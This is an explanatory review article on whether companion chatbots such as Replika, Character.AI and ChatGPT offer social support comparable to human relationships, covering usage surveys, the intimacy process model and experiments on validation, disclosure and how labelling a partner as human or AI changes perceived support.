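# Do companion chatbots provide social support comparable to human relationships? Evidence on validation, satisfaction and emotional intimacy

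## What are companion chatbots, and what would comparable support mean?

A companion chatbot is a conversational artificial intelligence (AI) system that a person uses for an ongoing social relationship. Some companies build apps for this purpose and market them as friends, mentors or romantic partners. People also form such relationships with general assistants like ChatGPT, which their makers intended mainly for information and work. Relationship bots have existed for decades. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* describes how they became much better at imitating human conversation once developers based them on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next words. Psychologists and communication researchers now study whether the support people get from these systems resembles the support they get from other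 people. The answer depends on the kind of support, the human relationship used for comparison, and how long after the conversation researchers measure the effects.

### The products and how a session works

Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, is one of the oldest companion apps. Users choose a character's looks, hobbies and personality traits, then talk to it by text or voice. The character can play a friend, sibling, mentor or romantic partner, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, though the romantic role requires a paid subscription. In 2026 Luka rebuilt the app with 3D avatars, video calls and a new memory system. Luka says Replika has more than 42 million users worldwide, but that figure does not distinguish people who signed up once from those who use it every night.

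Character.AI works more like a library of characters. Anyone can create a character based on a real person, a fictional figure or an original idea, and other users can then talk to it, according to *Character.AI* on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site. In a court declaration of October 2026, the company's chief executive said the platform had about 12 million monthly active users, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. Rijo (2026) cautions in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that the company had by then ended open-ended chats for users under 18, and that it is unclear whether the figures predate that change.

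The declaration was part of a bankruptcy case. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company warned users that it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. A buyer has since bid over $32 million and plans to keep the service running, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

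Three features set a session with a companion apart from an ordinary web search. The first is a persona, a description of the character that shapes every reply and sometimes includes an invented family and past. The second is memory. Replika stores some memories in a tab where the user can read, add and delete them, while a deeper layer draws on patterns across the whole history of conversations. ChatGPT also carries information from one chat to the next, but OpenAI tells users that it does not keep every detail. A companion may therefore recall the name of someone's dog but not last week's quarrel. The third is that the chatbot answers at any hour, and some apps also start conversations themselves. Claire Boine, a law researcher who signed up to Replika to try it, told Scientific American that within two minutes the app had sent a message saying that it missed her and offering a selfie.

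*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, a state law reproduced in the AGORA archive, defines companion chatbots as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. It excludes customer-service bots and most video-game characters. The definition depends on what a system can do, so it can cover a general assistant that was never marketed as a companion.

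### How many people use them

Estimates of use vary widely, mostly because surveys ask about different things. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of US adults surveyed in May 2026 said they had tried an AI companion app, but only 8% called themselves frequent users. Three months earlier, Pew Research Center asked US adults what they used chatbots for. Its *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% said companionship and 10% said emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support. Some of Verasight's respondents may have counted any friendly chatbot as a companion app, which would explain part of the gap. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes a Gallup survey that asked young people related questions.

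*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives the broadest figure, classing 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users". This group includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two-thirds of the group had used AI to entertain themselves, 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. ChatGPT was the most common chatbot, used by 83% of the group, compared with 8% for Character.AI, so research on dedicated apps alone would miss much of this behaviour.

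Using a chatbot socially is much more common than feeling a bond with it. In the Elon survey, 31% of the companion users (roughly 8% of all adult internet users) considered their AI a friend, and 36% (roughly 10% of all adult internet users) felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* reports a similar gap in a survey of the United States and Britain by the researcher Walter Pasquarelli. Nearly 80% of 18- to 34-year-olds reported some experience with chatbots for companionship, but fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 reported an emotional bond, and no other age group had a higher share. Most research on friendship and love with chatbots concerns the smaller group who feel a bond.

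### Kinds of support

Social support means help from other people, and psychologists usually divide it by what the helper provides. Emotional support is comfort, informational support is advice or facts, and tangible support is money, labour or physical care. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, apply this division to chatbots. Chatbots can offer words of comfort and advice, but not tangible support such as collecting a child from school.

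Support can also be divided into received support, the help a person has been given, and perceived support, the help that person believes would come if needed. Someone who is sure that her sister would drive over at midnight has perceived support, even if she never calls. The two are "only modestly related", according to the National Cancer Institute's *Social Support*, and perceived support seems to matter more. *Social support and psychological adjustment*, which pools 60 meta-analyses covering over 2,700 studies and 2.1 million participants, reports a correlation of .24 between support and psychological adjustment, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was stronger for perceived than for received support. *The relationship between self-reported received and perceived social support* (Haber, Cohen and colleagues, 2007) had already described perceived support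 as the only form that researchers regarded as consistently linked to health.

An experiment in which people talk to a chatbot for twenty minutes measures the effect of received support. A chatbot that is always available might help more through the user's belief that it will answer. But the correlations between confidence in support and adjustment come from research on human helpers. People who feel sure of their friends may also be better adjusted for other reasons, so we can't assume that confidence in an app has the same benefit.

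### How closeness develops

The most influential account of how two people come to feel close is the interpersonal process model of intimacy, which the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed in 1988. *Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco, 1998) sets out the model's steps and tests them. The process begins when a speaker discloses something personal, and the listener responds in words or by other signs. The speaker then interprets the response, and feels closer if it comes across as understanding, validating and caring. Understanding means accurately grasping the speaker's situation and feelings, validating means confirming that the speaker is accepted and valued, and caring means showing affection and concern. Over many such exchanges, the speaker forms a general sense of how intimate the relationship is.

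Suppose a nurse writes to her companion chatbot late one evening that a patient died on her shift. She then adds that she keeps replaying the afternoon and feels ashamed to face the family. Disclosing a feeling as well as a fact gives the listener more of her to accept or reject. The chatbot replies that losing someone after two weeks of looking after them would shake most people, that her shame makes sense given how much she wanted to help, and that it is sorry she is alone with this tonight. It then asks which moment she keeps returning to. If the nurse feels heard, she feels a little closer to the chatbot and probably answers the question, which starts the cycle again. If she takes the same words as a stock phrase, the process stalls. The reply treats her shame as understandable without telling her that she made no mistake. Validation in this sense concerns feelings and does not require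 approval of what a person did.

Laurenceau and colleagues tested the model by having students fill in a short diary form after every social interaction of ten minutes or more. Students rated how much they and the other person had disclosed, how accepted they had felt and how much intimacy they had experienced. The first study lasted a week and yielded usable records of 1,494 one-to-one interactions from 69 students. Students reported more intimacy when either person disclosed more, and feeling accepted accounted for part of that link. A second study, over two weeks and with broader measures, found that disclosing emotions predicted intimacy better than disclosing facts. The results fit the model well, but the same student supplied every rating, so someone already in a warm mood towards a friend could have scored all of them high.

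Reis and Shaver gave the speaker's interpretation more weight than either the disclosure or the actual response. Their model has become useful for research on chatbots because a speaker can form that interpretation whether or not the listener has a mind. Other parts of the model apply less well to chatbots. The listener is supposed to disclose things in return, but a chatbot's only past is one that somebody has written for it. If closeness builds up over repeated exchanges, gaps in a chatbot's memory should also slow that process.

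### Attachment, satisfaction, belonging and trust

Closeness in a conversation is only one part of a relationship. Attachment is a bond in which a person seeks to be near a particular figure, turns to it for comfort and suffers when it is gone. A person can enjoy talking to a chatbot without being attached to it. Relationship satisfaction is a person's overall judgment of how good a relationship is. *The Role of Relational Entitlement, Self-Disclosure and Perceived Partner Responsiveness* notes that satisfaction rises with intimacy among couples. Satisfaction also depends on what the person expected. Belonging is feeling like an accepted and valued member of lasting relationships or groups, so it usually involves more than one other person. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects the other to be caring, honest and reliable.

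Researchers measure most of these with questionnaires. On the UCLA Loneliness Scale, the usual instrument for loneliness, people report how often they lack companionship or feel left out. On scales of perceived support, they report whether they have friends to count on when things go wrong. The Couples Satisfaction Index includes a question about how rewarding the relationship is. *Examining Dyadic Stress Appraisal Processes Within Romantic Relationships* used a 16-item version of it. On a 12-item scale of perceived responsiveness, which appears in *Adult attachment and relationship satisfaction among young adults*, people rate their agreement with statements about a partner from 1 to 7. The intimacy questionnaire in *A randomized controlled trial of a 5‐year marriage checkup booster session* covers how safe it feels to be open. The Elon survey included some similar statements about AI.

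| What the item concerns | Typical item about people | Similar item about AI in the Elon survey | Companion users who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | How often do you lack companionship? | "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone" | 38% |
| Perceived support | Can you count on your friends when things go wrong? | "AI gives me the support I need" | 59% |
| Perceived responsiveness | "My partner understands me" | AI "understands me as a person" | 43% |
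| Emotional intimacy | "I feel comfortable telling my partner when I'm feeling sad" | "I feel comfortable sharing my true thoughts and feelings with AI" | 58% |

The likeness is partly superficial. The UCLA scale covers a person's life in general and doesn't mention a partner, so it can detect whether someone has become less lonely. The Elon item is about a motive for chatting, and a person could agree with it whether or not the chatting helps. Researchers often adapt a scale for couples by replacing "my partner" with a chatbot's name, which creates other problems. For example, one item on the responsiveness scale is "My partner responds to my needs in a timely way", and software that replies within seconds will score well on it for reasons that have little to do with intimacy.

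### Comparable with what, and for how long

Suppose the nurse feels calmer after her conversation. Whether the chatbot's support was as good as a person's depends on which person we compare it with, or on whether she had anyone to talk to.

The lowest benchmark is no contact at all. A person who is upset might calm down while sitting alone or watching television, because distress tends to fade with time. Researchers therefore give a control group something without social content to do. In a trial that Rose Guingrich, a psychologist at Princeton, described to Scientific American, newcomers use a companion app for three weeks while a control group uses word-puzzle apps. A chatbot that helps more than puzzles or being alone is useful, and for a person with nobody to call at midnight this may be the comparison that matters. But it doesn't show how the chatbot compares with a human being.

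Some studies compare the chatbot with a stranger. Participants talk either to the software or to a person they have never met, often through the same text window. In one experiment in the review by Smith and colleagues, participants spent 15 minutes with a companion chatbot, in an online chat with a person, watching videos or doing nothing, so the chatbot was compared with both a stranger and no conversation at all. The comparison with a stranger is fair in that participants have no history with either partner. But it also favors the chatbot, since typing removes a human's voice, face and touch, and few people would choose an anonymous typist as their main source of comfort.

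The highest benchmark is a close friend or partner. A friend may remember the nurse's first week on the ward, notice that she sounds worse than she says she is, and bring dinner. That friend may also be asleep or distracted, or may respond clumsily. Most people have this comparison in mind when they ask whether a chatbot can replace a friend, but it is the hardest to test because researchers cannot assign people long, close friendships. Most studies instead ask users to rate the chatbot and the people in their lives side by side.

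Each benchmark also needs a time scale. Relief straight after a conversation is easy to measure but is weak evidence about the following months. The nurse could feel better after every chat and still end the year lonelier if the chats replaced evenings with colleagues. Researchers call this loss of human contact social displacement. Practice at putting feelings into words could instead make it easier for her to talk to a friend later.

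### What different studies can show

A survey taken at one point in time can measure how common something is. For instance, when the MIT Media Lab surveyed 404 regular users of AI companions, 12% said they had come to the apps to cope with loneliness, Scientific American reported. Such a survey can also show which things occur together, but not why. If heavy users are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, loneliness may have led them to the chatbot, or something else, such as a divorce, may have caused both. Guingrich points out that people who answer surveys of existing users have also selected themselves. Anyone who found the app hollow and soon deleted it is unlikely to be among them, which biases the results in the product's favor.

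Researchers can learn the order of events by questioning the same people again after weeks or months. They can check whether people who chatted more in March had become lonelier by June, after accounting for how lonely they were in March. If so, the idea that loneliness simply came first is a much weaker explanation. Outside events can still distort the results, since a person who loses a job in April may chat more and feel worse for the same reason. People also drop out of long studies, and those who leave usually differ from those who stay.

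A randomised experiment deals with these difficulties by randomly assigning who uses the chatbot. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average in loneliness, personality and luck, so a later difference between them is good evidence of an effect. This holds only for what was randomly assigned, so if participants in the chatbot group choose how long to talk, a link between long conversations and loneliness within that group is as ambiguous as it would be in a survey. Experiments also tend to recruit newcomers, assign them a chatbot they did not pick and end after a few weeks. Someone who has spent three years with a companion they designed may respond quite differently, and the evidence on such users comes mainly from surveys and interviews.

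## Do a chatbot's validating replies make people feel understood?

Researchers have tested each link in the intimacy process model, in which disclosure leads to a responsive reply and then to closeness, with a chatbot as the listener. Most of these experiments consist of a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, so they measure momentary feelings more than relationships.

### What a validating reply does

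A validating reply names the feeling, gives a reason why it makes sense and invites the person to say more. The chatbot's reply to the nurse did all three. Naming her shame shows her that the reply is about her message. It is also risky, because calling her angry would make it obvious that the reply didn't fit her message. The reason has to draw on details she gave, which makes it harder to fake than plain sympathy. The question prompts her to disclose more.

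Some kind replies do little to make people feel understood. Telling a nurse who feels ashamed that "You did everything you could" contradicts her feeling and means approving of her conduct without knowing what she did. "That sounds really hard" accepts her feeling but would fit almost any bad day, so it gives her little reason to feel understood.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) uses a rating scale that divides responsiveness similarly. Paraphrasing the experience and asking about it count as understanding, while offering comfort or concern counts as caring. The validation items cover both affirming the person's feelings and agreeing with the person, so a reply that simply takes the user's side could score well on validation.

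A listener has to understand what the speaker means before they can give a validating reply. *Responsiveness in romantic partners' interactions* describes listening as the first step towards being a responsive partner. A text chatbot has only the typed words from which to infer the speaker's meaning.

### Do people disclose as much to a chatbot?

The process can't start unless people are willing to confide. *Digital Confessions* (Croes et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which 286 people talked to either a human or a chatbot, each in a more or a less empathetic version. The two groups rated their own disclosures as equally intimate. People who talked to the chatbot feared judgment less, but those who talked to the human trusted their partner more.

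The only thing that directly affected how intimately people disclosed was how anonymous they felt, so these two differences don't seem to have cancelled each other out. If so, a chatbot's advantage may come less from being a machine than from privacy, which an anonymous helpline also offers. An experiment of this size could also miss a small difference between the partners.

Other researchers reached a similar result by varying whether people believed they were talking to a chatbot or a person. Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* reports that participants disclosed as much to a supposed chatbot as to a supposed person, and felt similar benefits immediately afterwards.

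However, people seeking support discussed their problems in more detail with humans than with chatbots, according to Ohio State University's *Research shows human conversations offer value beyond chatbots*. Jingbo Meng, a communication researcher, analysed 1,232 statements from 114 conversations. Her results may be compatible with those of Croes and colleagues, who asked people how intimate their disclosures were, whereas Meng examined what people wrote. Someone might consider a one-line admission of debt very intimate without explaining how the debt arose. Guy Laban, who studies how people talk to machines, told PsyPost that his earlier work had also found that people disclosed more to humans at a first meeting. The newer experiment in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* suggests that the human label alone increases disclosure somewhat.

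All these experiments ask people to open up, so they can't show whether participants would have raised the subject unprompted. Outside the laboratory, chatbots may matter most when people would otherwise tell nobody. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, surveyed 270 people in 29 countries who used ChatGPT for emotional or mental health support. A 22-year-old woman wrote that she turned to it when she felt depressed or suicidal and could not tell anyone in her life without worrying them. A participant in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, a diary study of the therapy chatbots Woebot and Wysa, valued Woebot because "It will not speak out about what I said."

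### Warm replies and deep topics

Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026), in *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, separated two things that might create closeness in a conversation, whether the subject is personal and whether the replies are warm. In their first experiment, 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes about whatever they liked with a chatbot that ran on a popular large language model. Its background instructions made it warm and empathetic, made it factual and free of emotional language, or left it at its default. People who talked to the warm version felt closer to the chatbot, and considered it more empathetic and human-like, than people who talked to the other two. They also reported a greater sense of belonging after the chat, according to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*.

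The second experiment, with 158 people, again compared the warm and factual versions, but also varied whether the chatbot asked small-talk questions or personal ones. The personal questions came from the Fast Friends procedure, which psychologists use to create closeness between strangers. Warm replies again made people feel closer to the chatbot. Personal questions increased closeness only indirectly. People who got them disclosed more, those who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it.

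The intimacy model predicts this order of events, which resembles what Laurenceau and colleagues found in students' diaries about other people. The evidence is stronger for some links than for others. Telari and colleagues assigned the style and the topic at random, so these caused the differences. They measured disclosure and perceived responsiveness but did not assign them, so a participant's good mood could have raised both ratings and closeness, as in the diary study.

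The experiments also compared chatbots only with other chatbots, so they don't show whether eight minutes with a warm friend would have had a greater effect. The default version's weak results may already be out of date, because Alessia Telari told Dolan that many public chatbots have since moved towards a warmer, more human-like style.

In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner whose replies were either more or less supportive. The partner's style affected how people felt afterwards, but believing that the partner was human did not.

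### When the chatbot talks about itself

When someone tells a friend something personal, the friend usually shares something personal in return. Before ChatGPT, researchers used much simpler systems to test whether it helps when a chatbot does the same with made-up personal details.

In *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots*, Meng and Dai (2021) asked people to discuss something stressful with a chatbot or a human. The partner offered emotional support, talked about itself, did both or did neither. Emotional support made people see the partner as more supportive, which in turn reduced their stress and worry. It changed people's view of the chatbot less than their view of the human, so the same support relieved less stress and worry when it came from the chatbot. Support reduced worry further when the partner also talked about itself.

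A chatbot that talked about itself without offering support did worse than one that didn't respond to the person's stress at all, perhaps because it seemed to change the subject to itself. For example, a student might write that she is terrified of failing her exams, and the chatbot might answer that it gets nervous too. That remark might make her feel less alone if it followed a word of sympathy.

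Lee, Yamashita and colleagues (2020) studied the effect over three weeks in *I Hear You, I Feel You*. Their 47 participants, all students in Japan, spent seven to ten minutes a day with a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. The chatbot mostly followed prewritten rules and used Google's language-processing tool Dialogflow to handle open answers. Every student journaled with the chatbot's prompts and, every other day, answered sensitive questions, such as whether anyone had ever abused them. Two of the three groups also made small talk with the chatbot. It revealed little about itself to one of these groups and shared deeper thoughts and feelings with the other, which the researchers had based on a human counsellor's experience.

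Students in the high-disclosure group gave deeper answers throughout the study. The chatbot's openness also increased their enjoyment and their sense of intimacy with it. The group without small talk is a poor comparison because those students spent less time in friendly conversation, but the difference in depth between the other two groups doesn't have this problem. When students revealed something painful, the chatbot in every group only gave stock answers like "I understand" or asked them to go on. People can evidently open up to a listener that shows little sign of understanding them, which is useful for collecting sensitive information but makes disclosure alone weak evidence that someone feels understood.

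Newer work suggests that deep disclosure by a machine can also make people feel less close to it. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) gave 193 university students one short session with an AI counsellor that followed a fixed script. It looked either human-like or machine-like, and it revealed nothing, a little or a lot about its supposed inner life. With the human-like counsellor, students' ratings generally rose as it revealed more. With the machine-like one, intimacy was highest when it revealed a little and fell when it described deep emotions. Students saw the machine-like counsellor as less human when it went deeper, which accounted for part of the drop in intimacy. They did not find the deeper disclosures more inappropriate, so inappropriateness doesn't explain the drop.

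Lee and colleagues' chatbot had a picture of a handshake instead of a face, and its deep disclosures still helped. But their students had three weeks to get used to it. A chatbot's confession may feel strange in the first ten minutes and ordinary by the second week, although no experiment here has tested that directly.

### Replies that miss the point

A scripted reply can still respond to what someone said. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum created in 1966, mostly rephrased people's own statements. This is a limited form of understanding, but it is at least specific to the speaker. Smith and colleagues recount that people felt ELIZA truly understood them and even asked for time alone with it.

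In a laboratory experiment, Minjin Rheu and colleagues introduced a support chatbot as either an expert or a non-expert. They compared generic feedback with contingent feedback, which follows from what the person has just said. According to City University of Hong Kong, contingent feedback made people feel more validated whichever label the chatbot had. Generic feedback from a supposed expert made them feel less validated than the same feedback from a non-expert. People seem to judge a reply against what they had hoped for, so a stock phrase may disappoint them more when it comes from an app that advertises deep empathy than from a plain assistant.

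*Mediated Social Support for Distress Reduction* (Meng, Rheu and colleagues, 2023) compared chatbots with human support. College students under stress during the pandemic talked to a human supporter or to one of two chatbots, both secretly operated by people (the Wizard of Oz method). One chatbot was more responsive, with replies that followed more closely from what students wrote. Students rated it as warm and as competent as the human. They rated the human as warmer than the less responsive chatbot, and that warmth reduced their distress. They also rated the more responsive chatbot as more competent than the less responsive one, which helped them see their situation differently and so feel less distressed.

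The human supporter was still better than the good chatbot at prompting students to rethink their situation, so equal ratings for warmth don't guarantee equal help. People wrote the good chatbot's replies, so the experiment shows what an attentive chatbot could achieve but doesn't measure how often the software of 2023 achieved it.

### Outside judges and crisis responders

Ovsyannikova and colleagues wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of good experiences and five of bad ones, and collected replies to each from humans and OpenAI's GPT-4. In four experiments, 556 third-party readers saw the accounts with pairs of replies, one human and one AI, and rated both for compassion.

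In the first experiment, the human replies came from the five writers, out of ten, whom the researchers had judged most compassionate. The 54 raters gave the AI replies an average of 4.08 out of 5 and the human replies 3.50. The effect size, d, was 0.73, which is the average gap between the two ratings divided by how much that gap varied from rater to rater. Researchers often call a d of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gap was bigger for bad experiences than for good ones.

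The third experiment replaced these writers with five trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. The AI replies still scored higher, at 4.08 against 3.47. Raters who did not know the source of each reply preferred the AI's reply 74% of the time, and those who knew preferred it 62% of the time. In the fourth experiment, 58 raters who knew the source of each reply also scored how responsive the reply was.

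| Quality of the reply | GPT-4 (out of 5) | Crisis volunteers (out of 5) | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.23 | 2.99 | 0.51 |
| Validating | 3.54 | 3.24 | 0.59 |
| Caring | 3.24 | 2.69 | 1.02 |

The biggest gap was in caring. Responsiveness explained only part of the AI's lead in compassion.

These results are good evidence that GPT-4 could write a more compassionate-sounding paragraph than these volunteers, but weaker evidence about crisis responders in general. Only five volunteers wrote the replies, and they were trained for telephone calls, where tone of voice and timing matter a lot. Raters also found their replies no more compassionate than those of the selected amateurs, so the training seems to have given them no advantage in this written task. Length may also have affected the ratings. Ovsyannikova and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which health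 professionals rated ChatGPT's answers to medical questions as more empathetic than doctors', but ChatGPT's were also significantly longer.

### Why a good text may not feel like support

Judging a reply to a stranger is different from receiving one. The rater compares two texts and picks the better one, while the recipient usually sees only one and compares it with what she needed. The rater also can't tell whether the reply has named the right feeling. If a man writes that his father has died, a paragraph about grief will look compassionate to most readers, but he may mainly feel relief after a long illness, and guilt about the relief. He may also care who is answering and how much effort they made, since a friend who stays up until two in the morning to reply shows more care than the words alone would.

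Ordinary readers are not especially good judges of empathy. *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (Northwestern University, 2026) reports that language models identified empathy in text conversations almost as well as human experts, and much better than non-experts. Ovsyannikova and colleagues recruited their raters from the general public. Experts might have ranked the replies differently, but even they could not tell whether the person who wrote the message would have felt understood.

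Some studies come closer to measuring how recipients feel. *The AI empathy paradox* describes a study in which a team led by Joshua Wenger let people choose between an empathetic response from a human and one from ChatGPT. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated ChatGPT's responses as more validating and better at making them feel heard. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* describes a student trial in which a chatbot's messages contained more empathy than those of human peers, but the students who received the chatbot's messages ended the trial as lonely as students who had only kept a short journal.

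### What users say about feeling validated

Of the 270 ChatGPT users Luo and colleagues surveyed in April 2024, about 37% rated it very helpful for emotional support, 36% helpful and 26% a little helpful. Only one person found it no help. But the survey excluded anyone who had used it for this purpose only once or twice, so it missed people who tried it and gave up.

Many users described feeling understood, the experience that the experiments measure. A 25-year-old woman who compared ChatGPT to a close friend wrote, "I felt listened to and my feelings being validated instead of being judged". A 20-year-old man said that ChatGPT responded like someone who cared about the loss of his father, which led him to open up more, though he knew that no human was behind the messages. His account matches the cycle of disclosure and response in the intimacy model. In *GPT-Powered Chatbot-Based Positive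 Psychology Intervention for Well-Being*, a study of parents of autistic children, one mother said, "It felt like someone was comforting me".

Kind replies made others feel the lack of a person more sharply. One woman wrote that ChatGPT had tried to be empathetic but "couldn't understand how I really feel". Another said she "felt like a loser" for turning to something that was not even sentient. People who complained about the replies themselves often found them too general, which fits the experiments on generic feedback.

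The harshest accounts are about cold replies. A 28-year-old woman said that one distant reply had hurt her and felt invalidating. A 31-year-old woman was disappointed by an "official" response that urged her to seek medical help. Luo and colleagues suspect that replies like these came from safety rules that direct users to professionals when they mention subjects such as suicide, and that users mistook them for coldness in the chatbot. Referring someone to a doctor may be the right advice, but if the reply doesn't first acknowledge the person's feelings, it can seem like a rejection at a moment when they may have nobody else to tell.

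## Does knowing that the partner is a machine weaken the support?

Some of the ChatGPT users whom Luo and colleagues surveyed had few complaints about the replies themselves but were bothered that they didn't come from a person. Chatbots and people also write differently, so researchers have to separate the effect of knowing that the partner is a machine from the effect of the text's quality.

### Separating the writer from the label

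The most complete experiments independently vary who wrote a reply and who the reader believes wrote it. Suppose the nurse from the earlier example took part. Either a person or a chatbot would answer her message, and the researchers would tell her that a person or a chatbot wrote the reply, regardless of who actually did. This makes four groups, two of which get false information. Researchers can then measure the effect of the text by comparing the two kinds of writer, and the effect of the belief by comparing the two labels. They also look for an interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the other. For example, a chatbot's text might work better than a person's only when readers think a person wrote it.

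Simpler experiments give everyone the same text and change only whether it is labeled as coming from a human or a machine, which isolates the effect of the reader's belief. Others label every reply truthfully. This mixes the effects of text and belief, but it comes closest to ordinary life, where most people who confide in a chatbot know it is a machine.

### Closeness between strangers

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, ran two experiments with 492 students at German universities. Each participant answered eight questions from the Fast Friends procedure. Some got small-talk questions and others got personal ones, such as what their most treasured memory was. After answering each question, they read a partner's answer to it.

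No partner was online. The researchers had collected the answers beforehand from six students and from PaLM 2, a Google language model that invented six other students. At the end, participants chose one of nine pictures of two circles, which represented themselves and the partner. The circles overlapped more in each successive picture, and a higher score meant more closeness.

In the first experiment, everyone believed the partner was human. After personal questions, closeness averaged 4.48 among people who had read the AI's answers and 3.85 among those who had read the students' answers. After small talk, the students' answers scored higher, at 4.33 against 3.82, but the gap could be chance. The AI's personal answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. The AI probably did better on the personal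 questions because it disclosed more, although all its disclosures were fictional.

The second experiment used only personal questions and added people who believed their partner was an AI. Their closeness averaged 3.72, compared with 4.17 for people who believed their partner was human, so the AI label weakened the bond. They also wrote less, about 182 words in total against 198, and people who wrote less tended to feel less close. Even so, closeness in the AI group rose by about one point between the introductions and the end of the exchange.

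The data support the conclusion that believing the partner was an AI reduced closeness, whoever had written the answers. The paper's full title goes further, stating that the AI outperformed humans "only when labelled as human". The AI's answers had a clear lead under the human label and an unclear one under the AI label. But the interaction, which tests whether the label changed that lead, was not statistically significant (p = 0.155), so the study doesn't establish that the lead depended on the label.

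The procedure also left out part of what makes a conversation supportive, because the answers were prepared in advance and no partner responded to what a participant had written. In terms of the intimacy model, participants got mutual disclosure without an understanding reply. The human answers came from students who were asked to respond within 90 seconds, so they may not represent how people write when they are trying to make a friend. Kleinert and colleagues also excluded people with mental health problems, who may have more reason than most to seek support from a chatbot.

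### Feeling heard and cared for

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, used the same four-group design, but with replies that did respond to the participant. People described a complicated situation and received a reply from an AI or an untrained person, with its source labeled truthfully or falsely. According to USC Marshall School of Business' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, the AI's messages made people feel more heard, but believing that a message came from an AI made them feel less heard. The AI identified emotions better and gave fewer practical suggestions. Such suggestions can get in the way when someone mainly wants to be understood.

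The two effects roughly cancelled out. Ovsyannikova and colleagues note in their summary of the work that participants felt equally heard by the AI and the person when the labels were accurate. This is probably the most useful comparison for someone choosing between a chatbot and an anonymous stranger. It doesn't extend to friends, because people would value a reply more if they knew it came from a friend, and friends usually know more about the situation.

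*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on how labelling a reply as human or AI changes people's response to it. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations of their own and received replies written by an AI. Those who believed a person had written their reply found it more empathetic and supportive than the other participants did, and felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones after reading it. The pattern held for longer and shorter replies, different delays and different language models.

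The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. This makes sense if people accept that a machine can understand a problem but doubt that it can feel anything about it. Some participants suspected, without prompting, that their supposed human helper had used AI, and they rated the reply as less empathetic. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a similar effect, with readers rating medical advice as less empathetic if they thought it came from an AI (d = 0.27). Advice from a human working with an AI did no better than advice from the AI alone. If this also happens between friends, a condolence message polished with ChatGPT may be better worded but seem less empathetic overall once the friend finds out.

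These effects are small by the usual standards. The effect in the first of Rubin's studies was d = 0.34, according to a student's replication plan. An AI label with an effect of that size can make a good reply feel somewhat less comforting, but bad writing can easily reduce the comfort more.

### When the label makes no difference, or helps

In an older experiment, *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot* (2018), Ho, Hancock and Miner had people talk for 25 minutes with a partner they believed to be either a chatbot or a person. A person wrote the replies in both cases. Talking about emotions brought emotional, psychological and relational benefits, and these were no smaller when people believed their partner was a chatbot.

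Ho and colleagues had only about a hundred participants, too few to detect an effect as small as the one in Rubin's studies. They also measured the effects of a long conversation about feelings, whereas Rubin and colleagues asked people to evaluate a reply. Such a conversation may help mostly because the speaker puts those feelings into words, in which case the listener's identity would matter less.

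In Folk and colleagues' experiment on sharing good news, the partner's supposed identity likewise made no difference, and people preferred a supportive chatbot to an unsupportive person. A human label therefore does not guarantee better support, and a lonely person with dismissive relatives may reasonably find a chatbot kinder. Good news may be an easy case, however, because people who share it need enthusiasm more than someone to share a burden.

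More recent experiments found that people can feel better when told their partner is a machine. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 600 employed Americans to imagine arriving late for work and played them a recording of a rude supervisor. Participants wrote about the incident to a supposed coworker or a supposed AI system, then all heard the same recorded words of support. On a scale from 1 to 5, anxiety averaged 3.19 in the AI group and 3.73 in the coworker group. The AI group also felt less stressed and worried less about what the listener thought of them. A second experiment, with 1,099 people, added a supposed stranger from a support hotline, and participants responded better to the AI label than to either human label.

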